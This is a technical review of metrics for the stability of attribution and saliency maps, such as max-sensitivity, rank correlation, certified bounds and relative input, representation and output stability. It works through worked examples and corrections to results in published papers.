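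The size of the effect is easy to derive. Let a share $z$ of the pixels be zero in both maps, and let the other scores be positive and unrelated. On a scale where ranks run from 0 to 1, the average ranks of the zero and non-zero pixels differ by 1/2. This shared gap contributes $z(1-z)/4$ to the covariance and to both variances. The unrelated order among the non-zero pixels adds $(1-z)^3/12$ to each variance and nothing to the covariance. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

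$$\rho = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

| Share of pixels that are zero in both maps | Spearman correlation of unrelated maps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.98 |

These values agree with Sundararajan and Taly's simulation, in which random positive vectors with half their entries at zero had a correlation above 0.8. They also explain why the workshop paper found correlations near 1 on MNIST.

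If the map keeps its signs, the zeros rank between the positive and negative scores, and the inflation disappears when those scores are evenly balanced. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the original and randomised networks' maps dropped to 0. As they randomised more layers, different parts of a handwritten 8 also changed from positive to negative, which a map of absolute values can't show.

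Shared zeros can also inflate stability scores, even though random noise usually turns the black pixels slightly grey. Suppose the background pixels get small non-zero scores in the perturbed map, in random order but all lower than the digit's scores. If the background covers 80 per cent of the image and the scores within the digit are unrelated between the two maps, the Spearman correlation of the absolute maps is still about 0.69. Leaving out pixels that are zero in the original image avoids the problem. Cosine similarity doesn't have this problem, because a pair of zeros adds nothing to the dot product or the norms.

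The zeros can't explain the results on ImageNet, where few pixels are exactly black, but the signs might. Yeh and colleagues randomised only the last layer of a ResNet-50 and calculated the rank correlation between the maps from before and after:

| Method | With signs | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
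| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Square | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Most of the similarity disappears when the maps keep their signs. Using signed rather than absolute values also reverses the apparent effect of SmoothGrad on the gradient. Smoothing lowers the correlation from 0.17 to 0.10 with signed values, which makes the maps seem more dependent on the weights, but raises it from 0.57 to 0.62 with absolute values, which makes them seem less dependent. The differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars for them.

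Sundararajan and Taly claim only that the workshop paper failed to show the maps are untrustworthy, not that their reply makes the maps trustworthy. According to a note on the workshop paper, the later *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addresses their concerns. The two sides were partly measuring different things. A user looking at a heatmap of absolute values would see much the same picture for both networks, no matter how many attributions had changed sign.

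The case for keeping the signs is stronger in stability tests than in comparisons of different photographs. The sign of a pixel's gradient shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score. It can differ between a white bird on a dark background and a dark bird on a white one, even if the bird matters equally in both, which is a reason to ignore signs when comparing different photographs. In a stability test, the perturbed copy has the same bird and background as the original, so the picture's contrast can't be the cause of a sign change.

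### Multiplying by the input

Some methods multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a baseline, to estimate how much the pixel contributed to the output. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without this step separately, and their max-sensitivity scores for MNIST show why:

| Method | Without multiplication | With multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.86 | 0.56 |
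| Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Standard Integrated Gradients includes the multiplication, and the plain gradient doesn't. In their usual forms, the two methods score 0.47 and 0.86. The multiplication accounts for 0.30 of that gap, and averaging gradients along a path accounts for the other 0.09. Someone who compared only the usual forms might credit the difference to path averaging.

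Multiplication probably helps the unsmoothed methods because it shrinks the erratic gradients of near-black background pixels. It slightly raises the scores of the smoothed methods, perhaps because the noise in the pixels now enters the map directly. A linear model isolates this effect because its gradient never changes. After multiplication, each pixel's attribution is its weight times its value, so it changes whenever the pixel does. If a fifth of the pixels are white, the rest are black and all weights have the same size, random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel produces a unit-norm distance of about 0.13. The new map is still correct, because the pixels' contributions have changed.

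Multiplying by the input also raises the rank correlation between unrelated maps. Sundararajan and Taly repeated their comparison of absolute maps using only the non-black pixels. After they randomised the output layer, the correlation levelled off at around 0.4 instead of falling to 0. They traced this to the input, which both maps contain as a factor. When they multiplied the same digit by two unrelated random vectors, the average correlation was 0.424. A correlation of 0.4 between two such maps is therefore not evidence that the gradients are related.

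### Combining the colour channels

A colour image has three attribution scores per pixel, one for each channel, but most heatmaps show a single value. Gevaert and colleagues average the three scores and mention the largest absolute value as an alternative. An example in Quantus's documentation sums the absolute gradients. Taking absolute values before averaging can give a different result from taking them afterwards, because positive and negative scores cancel in a signed average.

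Suppose a perturbation changes a pixel's red, green and blue scores from (3.0, −2.9, 0) to (2.9, −3.0, 0), and the same happens at every pixel. The unit-norm distance between the two maps depends on how the channels are combined:

| Treatment of the channels | Score per pixel before | Score per pixel after | Unit-norm distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three | (3.0, −2.9, 0) | (2.9, −3.0, 0) | 0.03 |
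| Average with signs | 0.03 | −0.03 | 2 |
| Add absolute values | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Take the largest absolute value | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

No channel's score changed by more than 0.1, but the signed average gives the worst possible result. A stability score should therefore combine the channels in the same way as the heatmap that people will see. According to a comment in attribench's source code, its max-sensitivity function does not yet take aggregation into account, so its scores may be for different maps from the ones a user displays.

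### What "max-sensitivity" means in different sources

The table below shows how five versions of max-sensitivity score the doubled and reversed maps from the start of this section. The scores for Gevaert and colleagues assume that they scale by the l2 norm.

| Version | Scaling | Distance | Doubled map | Reversed map | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Each map to unit norm | l2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
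| Gevaert and colleagues | Each map to unit norm | l-infinity | 0 | 1.60 | 2 |
| attribench | Each map by its largest absolute score | l2 | 0 | 2.49 | $2\sqrt d$ |
| Captum default | Distance divided by the original map's norm | l2 | 1 | 2 | None |
| Quantus default | Maps unscaled, distance divided by a norm $n$ | l2 | $3.74/n$ | $7.48/n$ | None |

Quantus's documentation doesn't specify which array the norm $n$ belongs to. If it is the original map, the scores match Captum's. If it is the input, multiplying an attribution method's output by ten multiplies its max-sensitivity by ten. The documentation is also inconsistent about normalisation, which would divide each map by its maximum. It is off by default in the function's signature but on by default in the setting's description. Anyone reporting a Quantus score should state these settings.

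*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which derives several attribution methods from a two-player game, calculates max-sensitivity with Quantus. On a vision transformer, the plain gradient scored 1.290, SmoothGrad 0.597 and the most stable of the game-based methods 0.166. If the maps had unit norm, 1.290 would correspond to a cosine of at most 0.17 between the original and perturbed maps, so almost none of the original pattern would remain. If the score instead divided the change by the original map's norm, a map that kept exactly the same pattern but grew to 2.29 times its size would also score 1.290.

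## How do the size and kind of perturbation change the score?

Two studies that use the same metric and normalisation can still get different results because they changed the inputs by different amounts or in different ways. A radius that is a severe test on one dataset can be almost no test on another.

### Equal radii, unequal tests

If each of $d$ features changes by $c$, the l2 length of the change is $\sqrt{dc^2} = c\sqrt d$, which grows with the number of features:

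| Input | Features | l2 length of a 0.1 change in every feature | Change per feature if an l2 length of 1 covers all features evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine-quality table | 11 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 2.8 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.018 |
| 224 by 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.0026 |

On MNIST, an l2 budget of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white or to change every pixel by 0.036. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, the same budget changes each pixel by less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. An l-infinity budget of 0.1, by contrast, prevents any pixel from changing by more than 0.1.

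Random neighbours are closer to the input than the distances in the third column. Each coordinate of uniform noise between $-r$ and $r$ has an average square of $r^2/3$, so the length of the noise vector is about $r\sqrt{d/3}$. For MNIST at radius 0.1, this is 1.6 rather than 2.8. With 784 pixels, almost every draw has a length between 1.5 and 1.7, so the noise tests essentially one distance rather than every distance up to the budget.

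Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, used perturbations with l2 lengths from 0.1 to 2 for the wine data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. A length of 2 amounts to 0.60 per wine feature but only 0.036 per CIFAR-10 value. For Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they used lengths from 50 to 400 to get a similar strength.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, based the perturbation radius on the separation between examples with different labels. This gave 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for CelebA, a set of face photographs. Their approach makes sense because a neighbour that could belong to another class should have a different explanation.

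### Random sampling against an attack

Random sampling and attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case, while a certificate gives an upper bound because it is a proof that covers every neighbour within the budget.

The attack that Huang and colleagues use is a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random neighbours and scores each by how much its map differs from the original, with a negative score if the prediction changed. Neighbours with high scores are more likely to become parents. The algorithm exchanges half the pixels between two parents, alters a few at random, and repeats this for up to 500 rounds. It needs only predictions and maps, so it also works for LIME and SHAP. For comparison, they gave random sampling the same 500,000 neighbours per input and averaged over 100 inputs:

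| Dataset | Max-sensitivity, random | Max-sensitivity, genetic | Lipschitz constant, random | Lipschitz constant, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.5 | 328.1 | 40.2 | 314.9 |
| CelebA | 11.3 | 192.2 | 3.6 | 65.6 |

The max-sensitivity found by random sampling was 42 per cent of the genetic algorithm's on MNIST and 6 per cent on CelebA. Most of the studies described earlier drew between 10 and 200 neighbours, compared with 500,000 here. The genetic algorithm maximised the mean squared difference between maps rather than these metrics, so a better search might find still larger changes.

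The table also shows a weakness of sampled Lipschitz constants. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise of radius 0.03 almost always has a length of about 0.96, which is also the ratio of the sampled max-sensitivity to the sampled Lipschitz constant. The sampled constant is therefore little more than max-sensitivity divided by a fixed number.

### A certificate for smoothed maps

The 2024 certificate by Wang and Kong applies to a map $h(x)$ that averages the attribution maps of all points within an l2 distance $r$ of the input. If a perturbation moves the input by $\epsilon$, the ball of points moves with it. Points that lie in both balls contribute equally to both averages, so only the parts that don't overlap can cause a difference. Let $V_S$ be the volume of one ball, $V_U$ the total volume of the non-overlapping parts, and $M$ an upper limit on the l2 norm of any single map. Then the averaged map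 changes by at most

$$a = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S}$$

Wang and Kong turn this into a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the two averaged maps:

$$T = \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + a^2}}$$

This step contains an error. The formula assumes that the most damaging change is at right angles to the original map, but a change that also shortens the map can turn it further. Take the map (1, 0) and $a = 0.5$. A change at right angles gives (1, 0.5), with a cosine of 0.894. The change (−0.25, 0.433) has the same length and gives (0.75, 0.433), with a cosine of 0.866. The correct bound is

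$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{a^2}{\|h(x)\|^2}} \quad \text{if } a < \|h(x)\|$$

If $a$ is at least $\|h(x)\|$, there is no guarantee, because the change could cancel the map or reverse it.

The correction matters because $T$ is below 0.71 whenever $a$ exceeds $\|h(x)\|$. For budgets of 0.5 and above, Wang and Kong report bounds of 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet. None of these bounds holds after the correction. Even in the most favourable MNIST setting, with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $r = 3.5$, the two balls share less than 5 per cent of their volume. This makes $a$ about $1.9M$, while $\|h(x)\|$ is at most $M$ because $h(x)$ is an average of maps no longer than $M$. With those volumes, even the published formula gives at most 0.46, so the experiments apparently used too small a value of $M$.

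A useful guarantee would require very heavy smoothing. Under the corrected formula, certifying a cosine of 0.9 for $\epsilon = 0.5$ requires the balls to share at least 78 per cent of their volume. That takes noise of about 0.9 per pixel value for any image size, which would obscure the image when pixel values range from 0 to 1. Wang and Kong give much smaller radii for this guarantee on ordinary networks, 5.2 for MNIST and 75 for ImageNet, both about 0.19 per pixel value.

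On MNIST, none of the 200,000 attacked images in each setting (20 attacks per image) violated the published bound. This doesn't confirm the certificate, because a better attack could still violate it. The paper also presents small gaps between the bound and the attacked maps on CIFAR-10 as evidence that the bound is tight, but it plots only the 200 smallest of the 10,000 gaps.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats an attribution map as a segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class, and certifies each pixel separately. Per-pixel certificates are easier to use than a single cosine similarity for the whole image because they show which parts of the map will stay the same when the input is perturbed.

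### A bound for methods that remove features

Lin and colleagues extend a bound proved by Khan and colleagues for methods that score features by removing them, such as SHAP and occlusion. If the model has Lipschitz constant $L$, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ moves the map by at most $2\sqrt d\,L\epsilon$ in l2. Khan and colleagues proved this only for removed features replaced with zeros. Lin and colleagues allow any fixed replacement values, or an average over values drawn from the data. They also let the replacement values depend on the remaining features, so that someone with a high income gets a plausible tax bill. The $L$ in the bound then becomes $L + 2BC$, where $B$ is the largest possible output and $C$ measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes with the known ones. $C$ is zero when the features are independent, but can be very large when one feature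 nearly duplicates another.

Lin and colleagues tested the bound on a logistic regression with four features, using 2,500 pairs of inputs and perturbations at each of 50 perturbation lengths $\epsilon$ up to 2. The measured changes always stayed below the bound, usually by a wide margin. With the coefficients that generated the labels, (5, 0, 3, 1), $L$ is about 1.48 and the bound is $5.9\epsilon$. Each score is an average difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and two maps of four scores can't be more than 4 apart. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.68, the bound is larger than this maximum and so is uninformative. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative and attribute this to using a single $L$ for the whole input space.

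### How bad, or how often?

Huang and colleagues also estimate how common bad neighbours are, which a worst case doesn't show. Their measure is the share of the ball in which the prediction stays the same but the Pearson correlation between the maps' scores falls below 0.4.

Since this share can be tiny, a technique called subset simulation estimates it in stages. It finds the worst 10 per cent of a random sample, generates more neighbours like those, finds the worst 10 per cent of the new group, and so on. Six such stages reach a share of one in a million. In one MNIST comparison, where the average probability was about five in a million, subset simulation needed 15,000 neighbours, while plain sampling would have needed about 11 million for the same precision.

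The worst case and the probability can point in opposite directions. In the table below, some networks had a training penalty on large input gradients:

| Dataset | Training | Lowest correlation found | Probability of a correlation below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.06 | 2 in 100 |
| MNIST | Gradient penalty | 0.10 | 1.5 in 10 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.02 | 8 in a billion |
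| CIFAR-10 | Gradient penalty | 0.01 | 0.4 in a billion |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 0.08 | 0.4 in a billion |
| CelebA | Gradient penalty | 0.06 | 3 in $10^{31}$ |

On CelebA, the penalty made bad neighbours about $10^{21}$ times rarer but slightly worsened the worst one found. It therefore doesn't help against tampering, and it helps little against random noise because the probability of a bad neighbour was already negligible, at 0.4 in a billion. The MNIST improvement is the one a user might notice. These probabilities come from averages of logarithms over 100 images, so bad neighbours could still be common for a few images.

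Huang and colleagues also compared attribution methods on MNIST at one perturbation radius, 0.3. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients did best on both the worst-case and probability measures, while Guided Backpropagation and the gradient multiplied by the input did badly on both.

### Which neighbours should count?

Many studies discard neighbours for which the predicted label changes. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes the neighbours across the decision boundary, where the maps may change most. Discarding them also hides the reverse failure, in which the prediction changes but the map stays the same. Huang and colleagues count these cases separately.

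Filtering can also change the perturbation budget. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tuned their noise on each tabular dataset so that at least 95 per cent of neighbours kept their label. The resulting standard deviation was 0.05 for the census dataset Adult but 0.001 for an ocean dataset, although they had put the numerical features of both on a common scale. A stability score for the ocean data therefore reflects much smaller changes to the input than one for Adult.

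A neighbour can keep its label and still be unrealistic. Suppose two features are always equal in real data, such as the same salary recorded twice. A model with weights (5, 0) on them and a model with weights (0, 5) give the same output for every real input. Independent noise makes the two salaries differ, so the models' outputs differ too. These noisy inputs lie off the data manifold, the thin region of feature space that real data occupies. A stability test that uses them partly measures behaviour that the training data never determined.

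Using real cases as neighbours avoids this problem but may leave few of them. Vascotto and colleagues instead generate new points between real ones:

1. Divide the validation data into clusters of about ten points and represent each cluster by its medoid, the most central real point.
2. For the input to be explained, find its cluster and pick at random one of the medoids nearest to that cluster's own.
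3. Move each numerical feature a small fraction of the way towards the chosen medoid, typically 5 per cent.
4. Replace each categorical feature with the medoid's value, typically with a probability of 5 per cent.
5. Repeat to get at least 100 neighbours and discard those with a different predicted label.

The stability score is the average Spearman correlation between the original map and the neighbours' maps. (They say that it lies between 0 and 1 by definition, but an average of correlations can be negative.)

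The medoid neighbours gave higher average scores than random noise. Vascotto and colleagues see this as confirmation, since they had required in advance that a good estimator score higher on the manifold. But the two kinds of neighbour also differ in their distance from the input. When the random scheme changes a categorical feature, it always picks a new value, whereas the medoid often has the same value already. On Adult, which has seven categorical features, a 5 per cent chance of changing each one gives an average of 0.35 categorical changes per random neighbour. If the medoid matches the input on five of the seven, the average falls to 0.10. Some of the extra stability may come from these smaller perturbations.

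They also ran a test that doesn't assume the answer. They trained three networks per dataset and asked whether inputs on which the networks agree have higher stability scores than inputs on which they disagree. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random input of the first type scores higher than one of the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures below are for an explanation that combines the rankings from DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation:

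| Dataset | Test inputs with disagreement | AUC, medoid neighbours | AUC, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| White wine | 14 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Beans | 23 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Bank marketing | 56 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Adult | 101 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Heloc (credit) | 125 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Ocean | about 1,550 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Medoid neighbours did better than random noise on five of the seven datasets, but the largest difference was on Adult, where random noise did better. The cancer result is based on four inputs. Realistic neighbours are a sensible choice for studying how explanations vary in practice, but these results don't show that they measure stability more accurately.

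The later paper *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) keeps the same score, medoid neighbours and label filter. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025), which explains frost predictions, compared the two kinds of neighbour for Integrated Gradients and found that the scores differed, most of all for the minority class. One possible reason is that a rare class has few medoids, so the nearest one may be far away or belong to the other class.

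### Does the order of methods depend on the budget?

It can. Suppose method A's map drifts steadily, by 10 times the distance moved, while method B's map stays constant up to a distance of 0.05 and then jumps by 1. Their max-sensitivity scores are:

| Radius | Method A | Method B | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | B |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 1 | A |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 1 | B |

The ranking reverses twice as the radius changes, so a study that tests only one radius could report either method as the winner. Plotting the score against the radius would show both reversals.

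Lin and colleagues compared networks rather than attribution methods. They varied weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, and measured how far SHAP maps moved under perturbations with l2 lengths of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. On the wine data and MNIST, more weight decay meant smaller changes at every length.

SmoothGrad is a case where the budget should matter a great deal. Averaging over noise removes fluctuations in the gradient that are short compared with the noise and leaves long ones almost intact. Suppose that along some direction a gradient score is the sum of two waves of height 1, with wavelengths of $2\sigma$ and $20\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of SmoothGrad's noise. Averaging multiplies the height of a wave with wavelength $\lambda$ by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$, which is 0.007 for the short wave and 0.95 for the long one. For an input at the peak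 of both waves, the largest changes are:

| Test radius | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | 2.05 | 0.06 | 34 |
| $3\sigma$ | 2.41 | 0.41 | 5.9 |
| $10\sigma$ | 3.95 | 1.90 | 2.1 |

At a radius of $\sigma$ or less, almost all the change in the plain gradient comes from the short wave, which SmoothGrad removes. At larger radii, the long wave also contributes, and SmoothGrad's advantage shrinks.

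The usual test uses perturbations in the range that favours SmoothGrad. At an l-infinity radius of 0.1, uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.058 per pixel, while Smilkov and colleagues recommend smoothing noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise in the test therefore typically moves the input by less than $\sigma$ along any given direction. An attacker limited to the same radius can coordinate changes of 0.1 across all pixels, which on MNIST moves the input by 2.8 along a single direction, or 14 to 28 times $\sigma$. A good score under random noise is thus weak evidence that SmoothGrad would withstand an attack.

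Wang and Kong attacked smoothed maps directly, on CIFAR-10. For an ordinarily trained network, smoothing raised the top-1,000 overlap (0.33 by chance) from 0.34 to 0.39 for gradient maps and from 0.47 to 0.53 for Integrated Gradients. For two of the three networks trained to resist attacks, smoothing lowered the overlap by 0.03 to 0.04 for both methods. The smoothing radius of 0.5 amounts to only 0.009 per colour value, however, so SmoothGrad might do better at its usual noise level.

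## Should a change in the explanation be judged against the change in the model?

A model can give an input and a very close neighbour the same label but compute the prediction differently for each. Suppose a loan model's score is the larger of two numbers, income and savings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant with income 0.71 and savings 0.70 scores 0.71, and the gradient map is (1, 0) because only income affects the score. An applicant with income 0.70 and savings 0.71 gets the same score, but the map is (0, 1). Both maps are correct, even though they attribute the score to different features.

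Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, raise this kind of objection to the local Lipschitz ratio, which compares the inputs and the maps but leaves out what the model did in between. They illustrate it with a small network trained on points arranged in circles. Every perturbed copy of a test point kept its label, but for some copies the activations of the hidden units were far from the original's and similar to those of the other class. They argue that explanations should differ at such points. (A separate question, which Lin and colleagues also study, is how far the map moves when the input stays the same and the model itself changes.)

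### Three denominators

Agarwal and colleagues propose three metrics. Relative input stability is

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')}{\Phi(x)} \right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\| \dfrac{x-x'}{x} \right\|_p,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

where the outer maximum covers the neighbours with the same predicted label. The numerator divides the change in each feature's score by that feature's original score, then combines these fractional changes with an $l_p$ norm. The denominator does the same for the input values, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

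Relative representation stability (RRS) has the same numerator but replaces the input values in the denominator with the activations of a hidden layer. Relative output stability (ROS) divides by $\|h(x)-h(x')\|_p$, where $h$ gives the model's logits. Despite their names, all three metrics measure instability, so lower is better. ROS isn't fully relative, because it uses the absolute change in the logits. Doubling all the logits doesn't change the labels or the fractional changes in a logit's gradient map, but it halves ROS.

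The attribution method affects only the numerator. If method A's map changes twice as much as method B's for a given neighbour, A's ratio is twice B's under all three metrics. The choice of denominator can change which of two methods ranks higher only by changing which neighbour gives the maximum, or which inputs weigh most in the average. So these metrics make rather limited use of information about the model.

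### Scores near zero

Dividing each change by the feature's own score lets an unimportant feature dominate the result. Take a loan map with scores of 0.40 for income, −0.30 for debt, 0.20 for years in current job and 0.001 for savings:

| Change in the map | Numerator, feature by feature | Numerator, whole-map norms |
|---|---|---|
| Income and years in job swap scores | 1.12 | 0.53 |
| Savings rises from 0.001 to 0.011 | 10 | 0.02 |

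Dividing each feature's change by its original attribution gives −0.5 and +1 for the swap, with an l2 norm of 1.12. The tiny rise in the attribution for savings gives 0.010/0.001 = 10, so it counts about nine times as much as a change in the main reason for the decision. If the norm of the whole change is instead divided by the norm of the whole original map, the swap counts 28 times as much as the rise in savings.

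An image map may have thousands of pixels with scores near zero, so the feature-by-feature version would mostly measure those pixels. If a score is exactly zero, the numerator is undefined, because the published formula has no floor for attributions. Input values near zero instead inflate the denominator, which makes any attribution method look stable. For example, a feature that moves from 0.001 to 0.011 adds a fractional change of 10 to the denominator.

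*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of explanation methods for tabular data by several of the same researchers, switched to whole-vector norms in its formulas. *T-Explainer* (2024), which introduces a gradient-based attribution method, still divides feature by feature. It reports that the benchmark's code replaced negative attributions with a small positive threshold, and so ignored instability in any feature that counted against the prediction. *T-Explainer* keeps large negative scores and applies its threshold of ±0.00001 only to scores near zero. This avoids division by zero, but a score that rises from 0 to 0.01 still counts as a roughly thousandfold change.

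Dividing by the norm of the whole map penalises methods with small scores. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested both kinds of metric on a ResNet-101. SmoothGrad's maps changed less than those of Integrated Gradients in absolute terms, with a max-sensitivity of 0.14 against 0.69, but more in proportion to their size, with a relative input stability score of 102 against 30. Both metrics used the same kind of perturbation, so the figures imply that SmoothGrad's maps had norms roughly 17 times smaller.

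### A correct change can still score badly

The income-or-savings model makes a simple test of the three metrics, because both of its maps are known to be right. A network can compute the larger of the two numbers with two hidden units, one for savings and one for income minus savings. Before the ReLU, their activations go from (0.70, 0.01) to (0.71, −0.01). With whole-vector norms, the relative change in the map is 1.41, and the ratios for this pair are:

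| Metric | Change in the denominator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | 0.014 | 100 |
| Relative representation stability | 0.032 | 44 |
| Relative output stability | 0, replaced by 0.000001 | 1.4 million |

The floor of 0.000001 is the default for relative input stability in Quantus. The representation metric was meant to allow for changes in how the model reaches its output, but the activations moved by only 3 per cent. The map changed because one unit crossed zero, which can happen with a very small movement. The output metric does worst because the two applicants have the same score.

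Something similar seems to happen in the benchmark's results for logistic regression. The gradient of the predicted probability is always a multiple of the model's weights, so it changes only when the probability changes. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a map that also changes when a rise in one feature cancels a fall in another and leaves the output the same. On COMPAS, the log scores for relative input stability are nearly equal, at 2.33 for the gradient and 2.41 for the gradient times the input. For relative output stability, they are 1.86 and 4.37. The cancellations between features probably explain most of the gap in output stability, and a map of contributions ought to change in those cases because the contributions have changed.

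Myana and colleagues split the change in the explanation into two parts instead of dividing it by the change in the model. Their method follows a path from a baseline to the input, as Integrated Gradients does, and at each step shares out the change in the model's output among the features. The explanation can then change because the output changes differently along the path, which they call the model response, or because the shares change. A higher temperature $\tau$ makes the shares more equal, and the paper's upper limit on the part due to changing shares shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$.

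The split is informative, but a change in the shares isn't necessarily an error, and they say that both parts carry information. The two loan applicants get the same output, so the whole change is in the shares. At $\tau = 3$, the setting they recommend, their method attributes 58 per cent of the first applicant's score to income and 42 per cent to savings. The percentages swap for the second applicant. This is a much smaller change than from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the method attributes 42 per cent of the first applicant's score to savings when the score didn't depend on savings.

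### The comparison of seven methods

Agarwal and colleagues tested their metrics on three tabular datasets: German Credit, COMPAS and Adult. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They compared the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, the gradient multiplied by the input, LIME, SHAP and a control that assigns random scores. In each test, they perturbed each of 100 inputs 50 times by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the continuous features and occasionally changing binary ones.

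No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output metrics, by an average of 12.7 per cent, though the paper plots logarithms and doesn't specify whether the percentage refers to them or to the raw scores. The smoothing noise had the same standard deviation as the test noise, and averaging is particularly effective in that range. Median scores were always lower for relative input stability than for the other two metrics. All three metrics have the same numerator, so this difference provides little information about explanations.

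They also derive a limit on relative input stability:

$$\mathrm{RIS} < L_1\,\frac{\|h_1(x)\|}{\|x\|}\,\mathrm{RRS}$$

where $h_1$ is the first layer and $L_1$ its Lipschitz constant. The last step of the proof turns the fraction upside down. Take a single unit $h_1(x) = x - 0.9$ at $x = 1$, for which $L_1 = 1$ and the fraction is 0.1. A step of 0.1 changes the input by 10 per cent and the activation by 100 per cent, so RIS is 10 times RRS, when the published limit says it should be less than a tenth. With the fraction the right way up, the limit is exactly 10 times. (The proof also needs whole-vector norms, which the 2022 definitions don't use.) No result in the experiments broke the published limit, which was on average 233 per cent above the measured value. A layer of 100 units may usually have a larger norm than a short input vector, which would hide the error.

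The later benchmark reversed the main finding. These are its log scores for relative representation stability on neural networks:

| Dataset | Random scores | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 12.77 | 3.06 | 1.98 | 11.47 |
| Adult | 12.03 | 3.98 | 1.97 | 13.98 |
| COMPAS | 12.88 | 3.96 | 2.83 | 17.21 |

SmoothGrad went from the most stable method to about as unstable as random numbers, or worse. The benchmark used different networks and whole-vector norms, but the smaller perturbation probably matters most. The standard deviation of the test noise fell from 0.05 to 0.00001, a factor of 5,000, and dividing by such a small input change greatly magnifies any sampling noise in SmoothGrad's maps.

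The logistic regressions support this explanation. On HELOC, a home-loan dataset, the log score for relative input stability was 2.75 for the gradient and 10.00 for SmoothGrad, so SmoothGrad's raw score was more than a thousand times higher. Smoothing can't make the gradient of a logistic curve change a thousand times faster, so sampling noise is the most likely source. *OpenXAI* states that every explanation method had a fixed random seed, but setting a seed once doesn't give every map the same noisy copies. Rerunning SmoothGrad on unperturbed inputs would show whether sampling noise is the cause.

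### Neighbours with a similar output

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness*, use the model's output to choose the neighbours rather than to scale the result. They want to separate the stability of an attribution method from the model's own resistance to small perturbations. With $F_y$ for the logit of the predicted class $y$, an input $\tilde x$ counts as similar to $x$ if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

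Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR) is the average l2 distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of such inputs. Lower is better.

Ordinary noise can fail badly to produce similar inputs. In one reported example, uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 changed the predicted label for about half the copies of an image, and widening the range to ±0.06 raised the share to 85 per cent. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.04, only about 25 of 1,000 copies kept the right label. This image may lie unusually close to a decision boundary. Still, the max-sensitivity tests of Yeh and colleagues use a radius of 0.1 with no condition on the label, and for an image like this one, the model would assign most of the neighbours to another class.

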